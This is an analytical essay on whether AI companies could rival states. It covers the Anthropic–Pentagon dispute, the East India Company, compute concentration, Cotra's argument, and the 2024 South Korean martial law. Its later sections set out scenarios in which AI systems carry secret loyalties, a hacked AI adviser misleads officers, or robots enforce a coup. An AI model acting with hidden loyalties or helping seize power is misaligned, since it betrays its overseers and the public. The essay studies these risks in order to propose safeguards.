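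A partial stake is cheaper but may bring little control. The government owns about ten per cent of the chipmaker Intel, but it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. A similar share of Anthropic would be worth $200 billion at the reported valuation. It could give the public part of the profits from AI without giving officials a say over the models. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by a group led by Cullen O'Keefe, proposed a way to share profits without state ownership, in which companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits.

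If the government owned shares in AI companies, it would have a conflict of interest because it also regulates them. If it held shares in OpenAI and none in Anthropic, it would make money by steering contracts to OpenAI. It would then be even harder to believe that a supply-chain designation against Anthropic was an honest judgement about security. Equal stakes in every large developer would reduce that problem, but the government would still profit from letting all of them take more risks.

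### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to self-police.

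The accord concerns how companies govern themselves, so it does not settle who decides what the military may do with their models. It is less voluntary than its legal form suggests. The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises, but the government remains a very large customer and has now won a ruling that lets it exclude a supplier without proving bad intent. Anthropic signed one day before the department's deadline for ending all use of the company's products.

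## Whether an AI company could gain the power of a state

Anthropic could refuse its government's terms but could not force the government to accept Anthropic's. Some writers expect that a leading AI developer will one day be able to impose its terms on a government. They often compare such a company to the East India Company, a trading firm that came to rule most of India.

### The East India Company

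Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on 31 December 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Successive charters let it found colonies and wage war, and from 1661 they explicitly allowed war against non-Christian rulers. But for its first 150 years it was a small power on the edge of much stronger Asian empires, and it lost a war against the Mughal emperor in the 1680s.

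The East India Company gained power in India as the Mughal empire broke up in the eighteenth century. Its soldiers defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757 and an alliance that included the Mughal emperor in 1764. In August 1765 the emperor granted the company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. From then on Indian taxpayers paid for its army, most of whose soldiers were also Indian. DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, a reprint of an essay by the historian William Dalrymple, puts this army at about 200,000 men in 1803. ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg column by Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, gives about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's army. For much of the eighteenth century the company's London head office had as few as 35 staff.

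The company governed badly. It raised taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people and perhaps many more. Its officials hoped to go home rich within a few years and its shareholders wanted dividends, so it behaved more like one of Olson's roving bandits than like a settled ruler, who his theory predicts will look after the people he taxes.

In 1772 the East India Company ran out of money. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year and passed the first of several laws to control it. A 1784 law put a government board in charge of Indian policy, and by 1833 Parliament had ended the company's trade, leaving it to govern India on the Crown's behalf. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, an act of August 1858 transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown. Its directors sent Parliament a petition drafted by the philosopher John Stuart Mill,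 and then gave up an army larger than those of most European states.

Parliament took 85 years to get from the first law to the last, partly because so many of its members profited from the company. Dalrymple says about 40 per cent of them held its stock, while Mukunda says that in the 1770s nearly a quarter held stock or drew its pay. On either figure, the company's shareholders gave it more influence in London than its soldiers could have.

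### What made company-states possible

The East India Company was one of many trading firms that Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire*, call company-states. These firms were run for profit, and their charters gave them the power to wage war, make peace and govern. The Dutch had one in Asia, and others operated in North America, Africa and the South Pacific. According to Blumlo, in *Review of Outsourcing Empire*, Phillips and Sharman argue that rulers created company-states before Europeans had separated public from private life. Kings already sold offices and hired regiments, so licensing merchants to fight did not seem odd to them.

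Rulers also needed the money. Norgaard's *Outsourcing Empire*, a review of the same book, stresses the growing military competition between European powers in the early seventeenth century. A charter cost the crown almost nothing, and private investors bore the losses if the venture failed. Distance mattered too, because a letter from London took about six months to reach Calcutta, which was too slow for ministers to run a war.

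By 1858 these conditions had largely gone. The British state could tax, borrow and administer on a scale that no company could match, and steamships and the telegraph had begun to speed up travel and communication between Britain and India. Most people in Britain had also come to think of government as a public duty, so they saw a firm ruling millions of people for dividends as an abuse. The company's wars had left it dependent on the state for money.

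The East India Company fought weaker, divided states with Britain's backing and never had to overpower Britain itself. It held its powers by permission from the English crown and later from the Mughal emperor. An AI company that wanted to follow its example would need a government willing to license it, or a way to operate without one.

### AI firms power by power

Today's AI firms have few of the seven powers that usually come with statehood, as the table shows.

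| Power | East India Company | Large AI firms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Collected Bengal's revenue from 1765 | Charge customers, who can leave |
| Law | Ran courts for its subjects | Write terms of use and close accounts |
| Compulsion | Could fine and imprison its subjects | None without a court's help |
| Armed force | About 260,000 soldiers at its height | None, though some sell to armed forces |
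| Intelligence | Kept envoys and informants at Indian courts | Can see much of what their customers ask |
| Protection from arrest | Largely its own judge in India; answerable to Parliament in London | None |
| Time | A charter that Parliament usually renewed for twenty years | As long as investors and customers keep paying |

Technology companies do have the power to withhold a service. In 2022, Elon Musk in effect vetoed a Ukrainian naval drone attack on Russian ships near Crimea by refusing to extend his Starlink satellite internet to the area. Bremmer, in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, notes that even the Pentagon could not change his mind.

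A veto of this kind is narrower than command, because Musk could stop an attack but not order one. It also lasts only until the customer finds a substitute or gets better terms. The Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine in 2023, and China is building a rival network under a state enterprise.

### Who owns the computers

AI companies are far ahead of governments in computing power. In 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputer was Summit, which the US Department of Energy built for science at a cost of about $200 million. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built with 200,000 AI chips for about $7 billion. Colossus needed as much electricity as 250,000 households.

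Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Companies' share of the machines' total computing power rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. The performance of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and that of the leading public machines by a factor of 1.9. At those rates, the ratio of company to public performance doubles about every two years.

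The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Governments publicise their machines more readily than companies do, so the real shift towards companies may be larger, unless intelligence agencies own a great deal of uncounted capacity. Newer estimates from Epoch AI show the same trend, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owning 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* credits Google alone with about a quarter of all capacity sold since 2022.

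Foreign governments have tried to catch up through what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", meaning computing projects that governments support in the national interest. These projects made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies seem to own most of them. A government can still benefit from privately owned computers by renting time on them, just as OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computers they use.

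### Why spending is not force

The firms' budgets are now comparable in size to military budgets. In *Meta plans to spend $145 billion this year*, Hong (2026) compared Meta's planned investment with the 2025 military budgets published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Only the United States, China and Russia spent more. *Sju techbolag investerar nästan dubbelt så mycket som hela EU:s försvarsbudget*, on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, extended the comparison to seven tech firms and reported that they invest almost twice as much as the EU's entire defence budget.

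| Firm or armed forces | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| United States, military | 954 |
| China, military | 336 (estimate) |
| Amazon, investment | 220 |
| Alphabet, investment | 195 to 205 |
| Russia, military | 190 (estimate) |
| Microsoft, investment | About 175 |
| Meta, investment | 125 to 145 |
| Germany, military | 114 |
| India, military | 92 |
| France, military | 68 |

The firms' figures are forecasts for 2026, while the military figures are for 2025. Meta's revenue was $56.31 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Thubron in *Meta's AI bill keeps growing as spending forecast jumps to $145 billion*. Four such quarters would bring in about $225 billion, well over what the Greek government collects in a year.

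A company's market value and a country's annual output measure different things, but they are often compared, which makes Nvidia, at over $5 trillion, appear to match Germany. Market value is what investors would pay for all of a company's future profits, while annual output is what a country produces in one year. Germany's land, buildings and businesses are worth several times its annual output.

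Even a fair budget comparison shows only how much money each side has. Weber thought a ruler needed an obedient staff and control of the means of force. A defence ministry's budget pays for both, because soldiers who refuse orders can go to prison and the ministry needs nobody's permission to keep tanks. Meta spends its budget on buildings and chips, which are subject to the laws of the governments where they are located. Dalrymple's essay in DT Next reports that local opposition in the United States blocked or delayed 75 large data centre projects, worth some $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Residents used planning meetings and lawsuits to do this. Meta has also agreed to settle a case brought by American states and territories for up to $17.1 billion, nearly 12 per cent of the maximum it plans to invest this year.

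A rich firm could hire soldiers, but states decide who may do so on their territory. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had tanks and thousands of men when it marched on Moscow in June 2023, but it had got most of its weapons and money from the Russian state. It turned back within a day, and its leader died in a plane crash two months later.

### Which states could build a frontier model

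Few states could match these companies in AI either. American companies had trained 18 of the 25 largest models that Pilz and colleagues looked at. More recently, Poleg found in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database.

For now, a rich country's main obstacle to building a frontier model is getting permission to buy the best chips, rather than money. On the trend that Pilz and colleagues found, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2026 would contain about $14 billion worth of hardware, close to Denmark's annual military budget. By 2030 the figure would be $200 billion, which hardly any state could afford. American firms design the best chips, and the US government can block their export. China designs its own but has struggled to make them without foreign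 equipment. The United States can therefore build a frontier model through its companies without another state's consent, while China can try to at a disadvantage. France, Britain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are all investing in computing, mostly with American chips.

Other countries have to buy what these two produce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI sovereignty paradox at home and abroad* (2026), written after an AI summit in New Delhi, describes middle and small powers struggling even to get commercial AI products made available within their borders. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, tells such countries that they are late to a contest in which private firms already hold the places. In her view, the nation state is no longer the main actor in great-power competition.

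Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* summarises a more careful version by Emanuele Rossi of the Politeia Research Foundation. Rossi points out that an ally of the United States depends on both the company that owns the model and the American government, which can restrict exports on its own when it thinks its security is at stake. This fits the facts better than Newman's view, because a company has not displaced its government if that government can still forbid its sales.

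Jagannathan (2026), in *Techno-feudal giants worldwide have upended the state-corporation balance*, observes that Washington quickly relaxed its limits on foreign access to chips and to Anthropic's Mythos because they hurt American business. That is somewhat reassuring for a middle power, but it doesn't guarantee continued access, especially in a crisis when Washington might want the capacity for itself.

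A middle power can also run open models on its own machines, where nobody can cut off its access. It would then be some months behind the frontier (four to seven on AISI's hacking tests) and would rely on companies, many of them Chinese, to keep releasing new models. Only a few middle powers have something important they could withhold as leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips.

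### Bremmer, Walt and Mukunda

Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, called this shift of influence the "technopolar moment" in a 2021 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that a handful of technology companies now rival states for geopolitical influence and exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space. He saw three possible futures: states might reassert control, the companies might lead an order with weaker states, or the companies might replace governments as the main sovereigns of a global digital world.

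Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied that November in *Foreign Policy*. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reproduces his main points. He argued that people in an emergency turn to their government, not to the head of Apple. Companies have limited liability and legal personality only because governments grant them. The Chinese company Huawei lost its supply of chips because a government blocked the sales. Above all, states control the legitimate use of force.

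Walt was closer to right than Bremmer about whether companies would replace states. Since 2021, the US government has restricted chip sales to China and tried to exclude Anthropic from government work, and the Chinese government has brought its own technology companies under control. Bremmer accepted much of this in 2025, when he wrote that governments had begun to take back control. But he now worried less about companies escaping the state than about their owners capturing it. His example was Musk, who spent nearly $300 million to help elect Donald Trump in 2024 and received sweeping authority over the federal workforce.

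Walt's points do not rebut this newer version. A company that can steer a government doesn't need its own army, as the East India Company's friends in Parliament demonstrated. But Musk's case is weaker evidence than it looked, because he had influence only for as long as the president wanted him to have it. He left his government post at the end of May 2025, after about four months, and quarrelled publicly with the president within days.

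Mukunda's column also concerns political influence. At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, national leaders treated executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind almost as peers. Mukunda argues that power, unlike wealth, is zero-sum, so if these executives gain it, the people who represent everyone else lose some. For now the executives attend by invitation, but he warns that they could one day be the ones inviting national leaders.

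Mukunda's best evidence comes from a Democratic primary for a seat in Congress from New York, where AI billionaires spent more than $29 million supporting rival candidates. The winner had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed. According to ThePrint, Mukunda argues that the money still mattered because every politician now knows the industry will spend millions against someone it dislikes. That is plausible, but a lost race is an awkward example of irresistible power, and other politicians may conclude that they can survive the industry's opposition.

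### Cotra's argument

Bremmer, Walt and Mukunda all write about influence. Ajeya Cotra, an American researcher known for her forecasts of AI progress, asks whether a company could become stronger than a government. Her argument in *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026) has three steps.

1. As AI improves, people will need AI to defend themselves against AI. Software developers already use it to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Auditors, police forces and armies will follow.
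2. The leading companies are now within a few months of each other. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months will amount to a much larger gap in capability, and the leader's systems could become far stronger than anyone else's.
3. The state will then depend on the leading company or be outmatched by it. If the company sells its AI to the government but has trained it to obey the chief executive, the police and army will be full of double agents. If it keeps its best AI to itself, it might develop weapons that threaten even the American military.

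Cotra presents this as a serious possibility and says the second step depends on how quickly AI improves. The argument doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own, since a perfectly obedient system would serve whoever controlled it.

### Whether defence needs the best AI

AISI's hacking tests are good evidence for a weak form of the first step. In July, Free Press Journal reported a warning from the cyber security chiefs of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, that frontier models could make existing risk assessments obsolete "in months, not years". A defender who uses no AI will probably do worse every year.

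Cotra's conclusion depends on a stronger claim, that defenders will need AI as good as the attacker's. She compares AI to cars, which the police need to catch criminals who have cars. But the police don't need the fastest car, because they also have radios, roadblocks and number plates. Governments have similar advantages over a hostile AI company. They can disconnect important systems from the internet, as RAND recommends for the most sensitive model weights, and turn off the power to a data centre. These measures work better when a government knows where the attacker is, as it would with an American company. They would be less effective against persuasion or undetected fraud.

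### Whether a few months become a large gap

Suppose the leading company is *L* months ahead of its rival, and AI multiplies the pace of research by *k* once a company reaches a certain point. When the rival reaches that point, the leader will be *k* × *L* months ahead, measured at the old pace of research. If the lead is three months and *k* is 10, the gap grows to 30 months, about as long as OpenAI took to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If *k* is 1.5, it grows to four and a half months.

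*k* depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If AI makes a share *f* of the research *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, *k* = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*). The figures below are invented and assume that AI does its share ten times faster.

| Share of research that AI speeds up tenfold | Overall speed-up (*k*) | Gap from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 5.5 months |
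| 80 per cent | 3.6 | 10.7 months |
| 95 per cent | 6.9 | 20.7 months |
| 100 per cent | 10 | 30 months |

As AI speeds up some parts of research, the parts it can't speed up soon determine the overall pace. So a developer's statement that AI now writes most of its code, or leads some share of its projects, doesn't show how much faster its research is going. Such figures also come from the developers themselves, and outsiders have no good public measurement of *k*.

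Outsiders can see how fast the models improve, and on AISI's hacking tests they improved quickly in 2026. But the companies had also acquired many more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. The added chips could explain most of the models' progress, with AI researchers contributing only a little.

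Chips also limit how far such a feedback loop can go, because AI researchers have to test their ideas on the same machines that serve customers. OpenAI used about half its computing capacity for research in 2025, so closing all its products would only have doubled the capacity available to its researchers. Epoch AI adds that the top developers' computing capacity has grown faster than the world's total supply of chips because others still use much of that supply. Once the top developers use most of it themselves, their capacity can grow only as fast as factories make chips. Better algorithms could get around part of this limit, and AI researchers might be especially good at finding them.

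AISI's finding that open models had come closer to closed ones doesn't count against Cotra's argument, because AISI measures the lag in months, and her argument allows that lag to stay the same while each month matters more. The evidence from 2026 is compatible with a modest speed-up and can't yet rule out a large one. Her argument needs *k* to be large, which nobody has publicly shown.

### What a company would still need from the state

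An AI company needs land, electricity, chips and courts, all of which depend on a government. OpenAI and Anthropic are especially exposed because they don't own most of their computers. A chief executive who turned against the US government would first have to keep the cooperation of Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon or Google, whose other businesses depend on American law. The company would also have to pay its staff through banks that the government regulates. The weapons in Cotra's third step would need factories, materials and tests, which are hard to hide.

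This objection is strong if the conflict is slow and open. It is weaker if the company can attack through software, because a model that could break into banks and power stations would not need a factory. It is also weaker if the government doesn't know it is in a conflict. By the 1770s, ministers in London could have abolished the East India Company by law, but they lent it money because so much British credit depended on its survival. A government that runs its army and tax system on one company's AI would have similar reasons to hesitate before acting against that company.

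### Whether the state would step in first

A reader called Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. On this view, the executive branch would decide what the models are trained to value and when companies may release them. Linch did not find this reassuring, since it would also concentrate power.

The dispute with Anthropic supports the first part of the reply. American officials were willing to use extraordinary powers against a company for insisting on two contract terms, so they would hardly ignore one that was building weapons. But they knew about the terms because Anthropic had told them. A company that kept its best model for internal use would give them much less warning, and if research had become ten times faster, a six-month delay could equal five years of research at the earlier pace. Dalrymple, quoted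 in Common Dreams, thinks governments still have the tools to break up corporate power but lack "the political nerve to use them".

### Whether several firms will stay level

If three companies have equally good AI, a government that distrusts one can turn to the others. At the end of 2025, no developer had a commanding lead in computing power. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much each developer used, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, in millions. SpaceXAI is Musk's xAI, which merged into SpaceX in February 2026.

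| Developer | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

The companies also supply one another. SpaceX, for example, has begun to rent some of its computing power to Anthropic and Google. A supplier that noticed in time that a rival was getting dangerously far ahead could refuse to renew that rival's contract, if it was willing to lose the income.

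Cotra grants that the companies are close today, but argues that they won't stay close once small leads start to grow, so the table is not evidence against her view. She also doubts that governments could keep the companies level on purpose. It would be hard to do precisely, and a close race leaves each company less time to make its own systems safe.

### Cotra's two remedies

Cotra suggests two rules. Her first would require an AI company to offer for sale any model it uses internally. The government and the company's rivals could then buy those models, and no firm could build a secret lead.

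This rule conflicts with security. A model on public sale can't stay on the kind of isolated network that Thiergart and colleagues propose, and criminals could try to buy it. A narrower rule might give access only to government testers and vetted customers. That would still prevent a secret lead over the government, but it would help competitors less and would let officials choose who was vetted. Even under the original rule, a company could price its best model so high that few could afford it.

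Her second rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly training in a different loyalty. This addresses the double agents, because a model that refused illegal orders would be little use to a chief executive planning to seize power. The rule wouldn't settle what the model should do in situations the law doesn't cover, such as the use of autonomous weapons under American law. A company that sells worldwide would also have to decide which country's law its models obey, and a middle power might not want its ministries to run on a system that puts American law first.

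Both rules need an outside body to check that companies comply, as Cotra acknowledges. Inspectors would have to see how a company trained its models and what its staff used them for, which would require more access than most companies have ever given outsiders. A government agency is the obvious candidate, because it could demand that access by law. But inspectors who answer to a president would have difficulty reporting a model that someone had secretly trained to obey that president.

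## South Korea's martial law and the argument about AI-enabled coups

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea sent troops to stop the country's parliament from voting. The president, the parliament and the troops were all part of the same state, so an AI system built to obey "the South Korean state" would have needed a rule for which of them to obey. Proposals to put advanced AI under state control usually leave that rule out, which in practice favours whoever heads the government at the time.

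### The night of 3 December

The opposition had a majority in South Korea's parliament, the National Assembly, and had blocked Yoon's bills, cut his draft budget and tried to impeach a series of his officials. At 10.27 pm he went on television to declare martial law, the country's first since 1979, and blamed "anti-state forces" who sympathised with North Korea. The decree that followed, quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*, banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control.

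Under the constitution, a president has to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it, so Yoon had to keep the members from voting. Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling* sets out what he did. He told his defence minister to send troops, who landed by helicopter and broke windows to get into the building. He ordered the Special Warfare Command to "break down the door and pull out those inside". He phoned the national police chief six times, and the police closed the gates. Military counterintelligence began trying to locate more than a dozen politicians, including the speaker, for possible arrest. Other soldiers went to the election commission, where they took the duty officers' phones and photographed the computer system.

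Parliamentary staff and citizens barricaded the entrances while members climbed over the fences. At about 1 am, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. If the police and soldiers had kept out another 40 members, the motion would have lacked a majority. Yoon did not give in until about 4.30 am.

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December. His security guards turned away the investigators who came to arrest him on 3 January 2025, but a second attempt succeeded on 15 January. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him on 4 April, and his rival Lee Jae Myung won the election in June. In February 2026, a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection and his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years (Regan, Seo and Bae, *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*, 2026). A separate seven-year sentence, partly for using his guards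 to resist arrest, became final in July (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). He was then still appealing the life sentence and a 30-year sentence for allegedly ordering drone flights to provoke North Korea and justify martial law.

### Where the plan needed other people

| Step | Who had to cooperate | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Declare martial law | The cabinet, which must deliberate first | Ministers did not sign the declaration, and Yoon went ahead anyway |
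| Fly special forces to parliament | Commanders, pilots and airspace controllers | The commanders obeyed, but a colonel delayed the flight |
| Close the gates | About 300 police officers | They closed the gates, but many members got in |
| Clear the chamber | Soldiers inside the building | They broke in but dragged nobody out |
| Arrest politicians | Counterintelligence and intelligence officers | They arrested nobody |
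| Ignore the vote | The army, officials and the public | Yoon gave in before anyone found out |

Yoon could ignore the legal requirement to get the cabinet's agreement, but he needed soldiers to clear the chamber because nobody else would do it.

### Refusal or bad planning

The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* says the orders were carried out half-heartedly and met some active resistance. The Korea Daily's *Martial law forces of millennials and Gen Z resist unreasonable orders* quotes an opposition aide who thought the troops were pretending not to notice Assembly members coming in.

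I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* highlights Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the command that defends the capital. He testified that his superior had ordered him to bring lawmakers out of the building, and that he told the troops following him to stop before the bridge to the island where parliament sits. Another colonel in the same command refused for about forty minutes to let the helicopters into Seoul's restricted airspace, because nobody would tell him what they were for.

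But many people did obey. An opinion column in the Otago Daily Times, *Late-night South Korean antics a surprise to all*, argues that senior soldiers and police largely followed Yoon's orders until he cancelled them. The Constitutional Court later removed the national police chief for following orders he knew were unlawful, according to the Star Tribune's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*. Officers who faced dismissal or prosecution also had good reason to remember themselves as reluctant.

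Yoon also planned badly. He announced martial law before his troops had reached parliament, which gave members time to get there first. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that he didn't inform his cabinet and prime minister until the last minute, perhaps so that nobody could tell him it was a terrible idea. If that was his reason, he planned badly partly because he expected refusal, since a leader who can't trust his subordinates has to plan with a few friends.

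There is fairly strong evidence that martial law would not have failed without the soldiers' reluctance, since armed special forces were inside the National Assembly building well before the vote and only unarmed people stood in their way. It is much less certain that reluctance would have been enough without the crowd and Yoon's poor timing. A country also cannot count on soldiers being reluctant. In 1952 another South Korean president ignored the Assembly's vote to lift martial law, and a brigade of the same special forces helped carry out the military coup of December 1979.

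### Why a small group can win

A president who uses illegal means to shut down the rest of the state is attempting a "self-coup", or executive coup. In the podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, contrasts this with a military coup, in which officers take over abruptly. Yoon attempted his executive coup overnight, but most are slow. In Venezuela, for example, the head of state packed the courts and legislature with loyalists over many years.

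Davidson takes his account of military coups from the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so each tries to join the side that will win, judging by what the others seem to be doing. A regime that most soldiers dislike can survive as long as they all expect the others to defend it. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the army is already with them. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers believe the announcement and join, which makes it true. A tenth of an army can beat the rest this way if the rest don't know how many of them oppose the coup.

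Even after a coup succeeds, its leaders need people to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it eventually returned power to civilians.

### Three ways AI could change this

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove the need for people willing to help carry out a coup. They assume AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, able to outperform top human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design and to control robots that replace soldiers. They thought it plausible that such AI would arrive within five or ten years. It would add three risk factors for coups.

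First, a leader could have AI workers and soldiers made openly loyal to him. This could begin without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival hurries to buy robot soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. It doesn't settle which comes first, and nobody notices the omission until the head of state's orders conflict with the law.

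AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve their owner while working for someone else. A chief executive who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could tell it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. An army might eventually buy robots that run on one of those models. Forethought distinguishes this from a simple backdoor, which produces a fixed response to a rare input. A secretly loyal system would pursue its master's interests even in situations he had not foreseen.

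The last factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, hack military robots or design new weapons. A head of state might not need force if AI advice on elections, lawsuits and propaganda let him remove the checks on his power one at a time.

Replacing many people with one kind of system can change a plot's chance of success. Suppose that a plot needs five groups to obey, and that each has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all five obey is then 33 per cent. If copies of a single model do all five jobs and respond in the same way, the chance is 80 per cent. The real difference is probably smaller, because soldiers in Singh's account copy one another rather than deciding independently. The same uniformity can protect a country, because a model that reliably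 refuses one unlawful order will probably refuse the other four.

### The Korean night with AI: a thought experiment

No army has the systems this requires. The South Korean army is only testing squads that mix soldiers with AI-enabled drones, legged robots and autonomous vehicles, according to the OECD's *South Korean Army Tests AI-Enabled Manned-Unmanned Combat Squads* (2026). But suppose that in December 2024 AI loyal to Yoon had done the work of every soldier, police officer and official below the defence minister.

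With AI, Yoon could have planned for months without fear of a leak, and a competent AI planner would have told him to surround parliament before he went on television. The helicopters would have left on time because no colonel would have asked about their purpose. At the fences, drones could have recognised members' faces and robots could have blocked their way. Software that combined phone and camera records could have found the politicians on the arrest list within minutes. Staff inside the building held off soldiers who did not want to hurt them, but robots might have used force. If parliament had still voted to lift martial law, Yoon could have ignored the vote, as President Syngman Rhee did in 1952, and robot guards at his residence would not have let the investigators in on their second attempt.

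In this version, AI fixes both the bad planning and the reluctance, so Forethought's argument doesn't depend much on which one stopped Yoon.

Yoon's declaration would have been a hard case even for AI systems trained to follow the law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* observes that on paper Yoon seemed to have a legal basis for it. In The Korea Times (2024), a law professor called it insurrection, while a member of Yoon's party defended it by citing a 2010 Supreme Court ruling. A robot at the gates would have had minutes to decide a question that took the Constitutional Court four months.

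The order to empty the chamber was easier to judge, since the constitution gives the Assembly the right to end martial law. A law-abiding AI system might have patrolled the streets but refused to go in. But Yoon could have lied to it. Forethought warns that AI systems will by default have less context than people and be easier to fool. The human soldiers could see that the people blocking the corridors were parliamentary staff, but a robot might have acted on a false report that they were armed infiltrators.

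A third version requires even less loyalty. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10 per cent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing when authorities disagreed. Soldiers' inaction helped parliament in 2024 because Yoon needed them to act against its members. If AI systems loyal to Yoon had made up a tenth of the force and entered the chamber, inaction by the rest would have helped him, because they would not have stopped the loyal systems.

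### President, general and chief executive

Forethought worries about three kinds of plotter, who start from very different positions.

| | Already has | Lacks | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Legal command of the army and police | Subordinates willing to break the law; usually, control of how models are trained | Soldiers and officials who do not refuse |
| Military faction | Weapons, bases and trained people | Legal authority, public support and the loyalty of other units | Control of other units' systems, or false advice to their officers |
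| Company executive | The strongest models and control of their training | Armed force and legal authority | Secret loyalties in systems that the army buys, or weapons built by robots |

The head of government has the most direct way to stage an AI-enabled coup. Davidson points out that it might be completely legal in the United States to programme military robots to obey the commander-in-chief, so a president could ask for loyal robots. A president elsewhere would often depend on a foreign developer, which could refuse to sell. But after delivering the model, the developer might have no way of knowing how the army used it, just as Anthropic had no way of knowing how the American military used the version of Claude it bought.

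The main obstacle to a coup by a military faction is the rest of the army. In one Forethought scenario, most officers consult the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would serve the same purpose as Singh's radio station, with much less risk that somebody contradicts the announcement.

The executive has the longest route to a coup, because he has to get his systems into an army that will test them first, or build an armed force without the government noticing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use models they have not released, describes a possible first step, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system.

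Two of these people working together would have much more of what a coup requires than either has alone. If a government took over its country's leading AI developer, the state would own the AI, but the president would appoint the people who ran it, and so would have both legal command and control of the AI's training. For this reason, Forethought advises against merging all frontier development into a single national project unless other dangers make it necessary.

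### The proposed safeguards

Forethought's first safeguard is to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help insert secret loyalties or get around a developer's security. This resembles Cotra's rule that models should obey the law rather than the company, but it is also aimed at presidents and generals. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. A machine could apply that rule more easily than it could judge a declaration of martial law. But the rule alone would not have protected the Korean vote, because robots could have blocked the doors without firing.

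The second safeguard is to divide authority, so that no single person commands enough military AI to stage a coup. Junior officers could each control a few machines, or large groups of machines could need several people's approval to act, perhaps with a court able to veto the order. Armies would also buy from several developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's AI could not spread to every weapon. Each weapon would have a simple off-switch that did not depend on the AI.

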